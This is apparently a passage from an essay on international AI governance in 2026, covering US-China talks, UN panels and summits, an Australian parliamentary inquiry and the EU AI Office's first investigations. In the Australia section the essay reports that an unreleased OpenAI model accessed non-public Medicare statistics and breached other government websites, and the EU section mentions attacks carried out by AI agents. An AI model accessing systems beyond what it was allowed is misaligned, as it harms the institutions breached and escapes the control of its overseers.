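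On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next presidential meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel is useful to everyone if it prevents a war, but it gives a third country no way to complain about either power. Both presidents have since backed the joint declaration against international courts that Myanmar cited.

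Outsiders have a place in the UN's work on AI, but little power. An independent scientific panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel has since published a report on AI agents, in which it urges governments to act before scientists fully understand how accidents happen (TecnoAndroid, *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*). By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

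On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025. But the organisers did not intend to negotiate rules, Goldberg writes in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. The secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to create a framework with independent oversight by next year, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* in The Brussels Times.

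Finland, Norway and over 20 other governments have proposed compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The article also criticises the Security Council's September discussion of AI, where the invited speakers were technology executives and one scientist, and nobody from poorer countries spoke except government representatives. The proposed agency would at least have a recognised right to judge, but it could do little about a state that refused to let it in.

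### Australia and the European Union call companies to account

Foreigners have had more success holding AI companies to account than they have had with the companies' home governments. On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and it breached several other government websites that month. OpenAI learnt of the Medicare breach in August. It did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the model had not reached any personal health records.

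On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He promised that the company would give immediate warnings in future and review its tests back to November 2025. He also supported compulsory reporting of breaches. Sam Altman had declined to appear.

The hearing got an explanation, an apology and some promises from a foreign company, which is more than the relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo have had from the US government. But Australia relied on OpenAI for the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the breach might have gone unnoticed without the company's email. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials were slow too. The government has set up a task force and is considering new rules, but OpenAI has so far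 faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had powers to enforce the AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

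The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some were about safety, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about training data and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic have also received questions about the attacks their agents carried out.

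*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute over how far the Act reaches. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing, which may give the companies a defence. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A court may have to decide. The EU can still compel answers where Australia had to ask for them, because the EU passed its law before the incident and companies want to sell to its 450 million people.

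### Why leverage over a company may not reach its government

The US government does not sell AI in Europe, so the EU cannot threaten to bar it from the European market. The AI Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. European law therefore covers a model that helps a European bank assess loans, but not one that picks targets for an American drone.

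Washington can also defend its companies. When the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

Foreign pressure could still constrain a government by making companies unwilling to do certain work for it. Pressure from a company's own employees has done this once. In 2018, after thousands of them objected, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, so a foreign regulator would have to persuade every capable company to refuse. An American company given contradictory orders by Brussels and Washington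 would almost certainly obey Washington, which can prosecute its executives and seize its computers.
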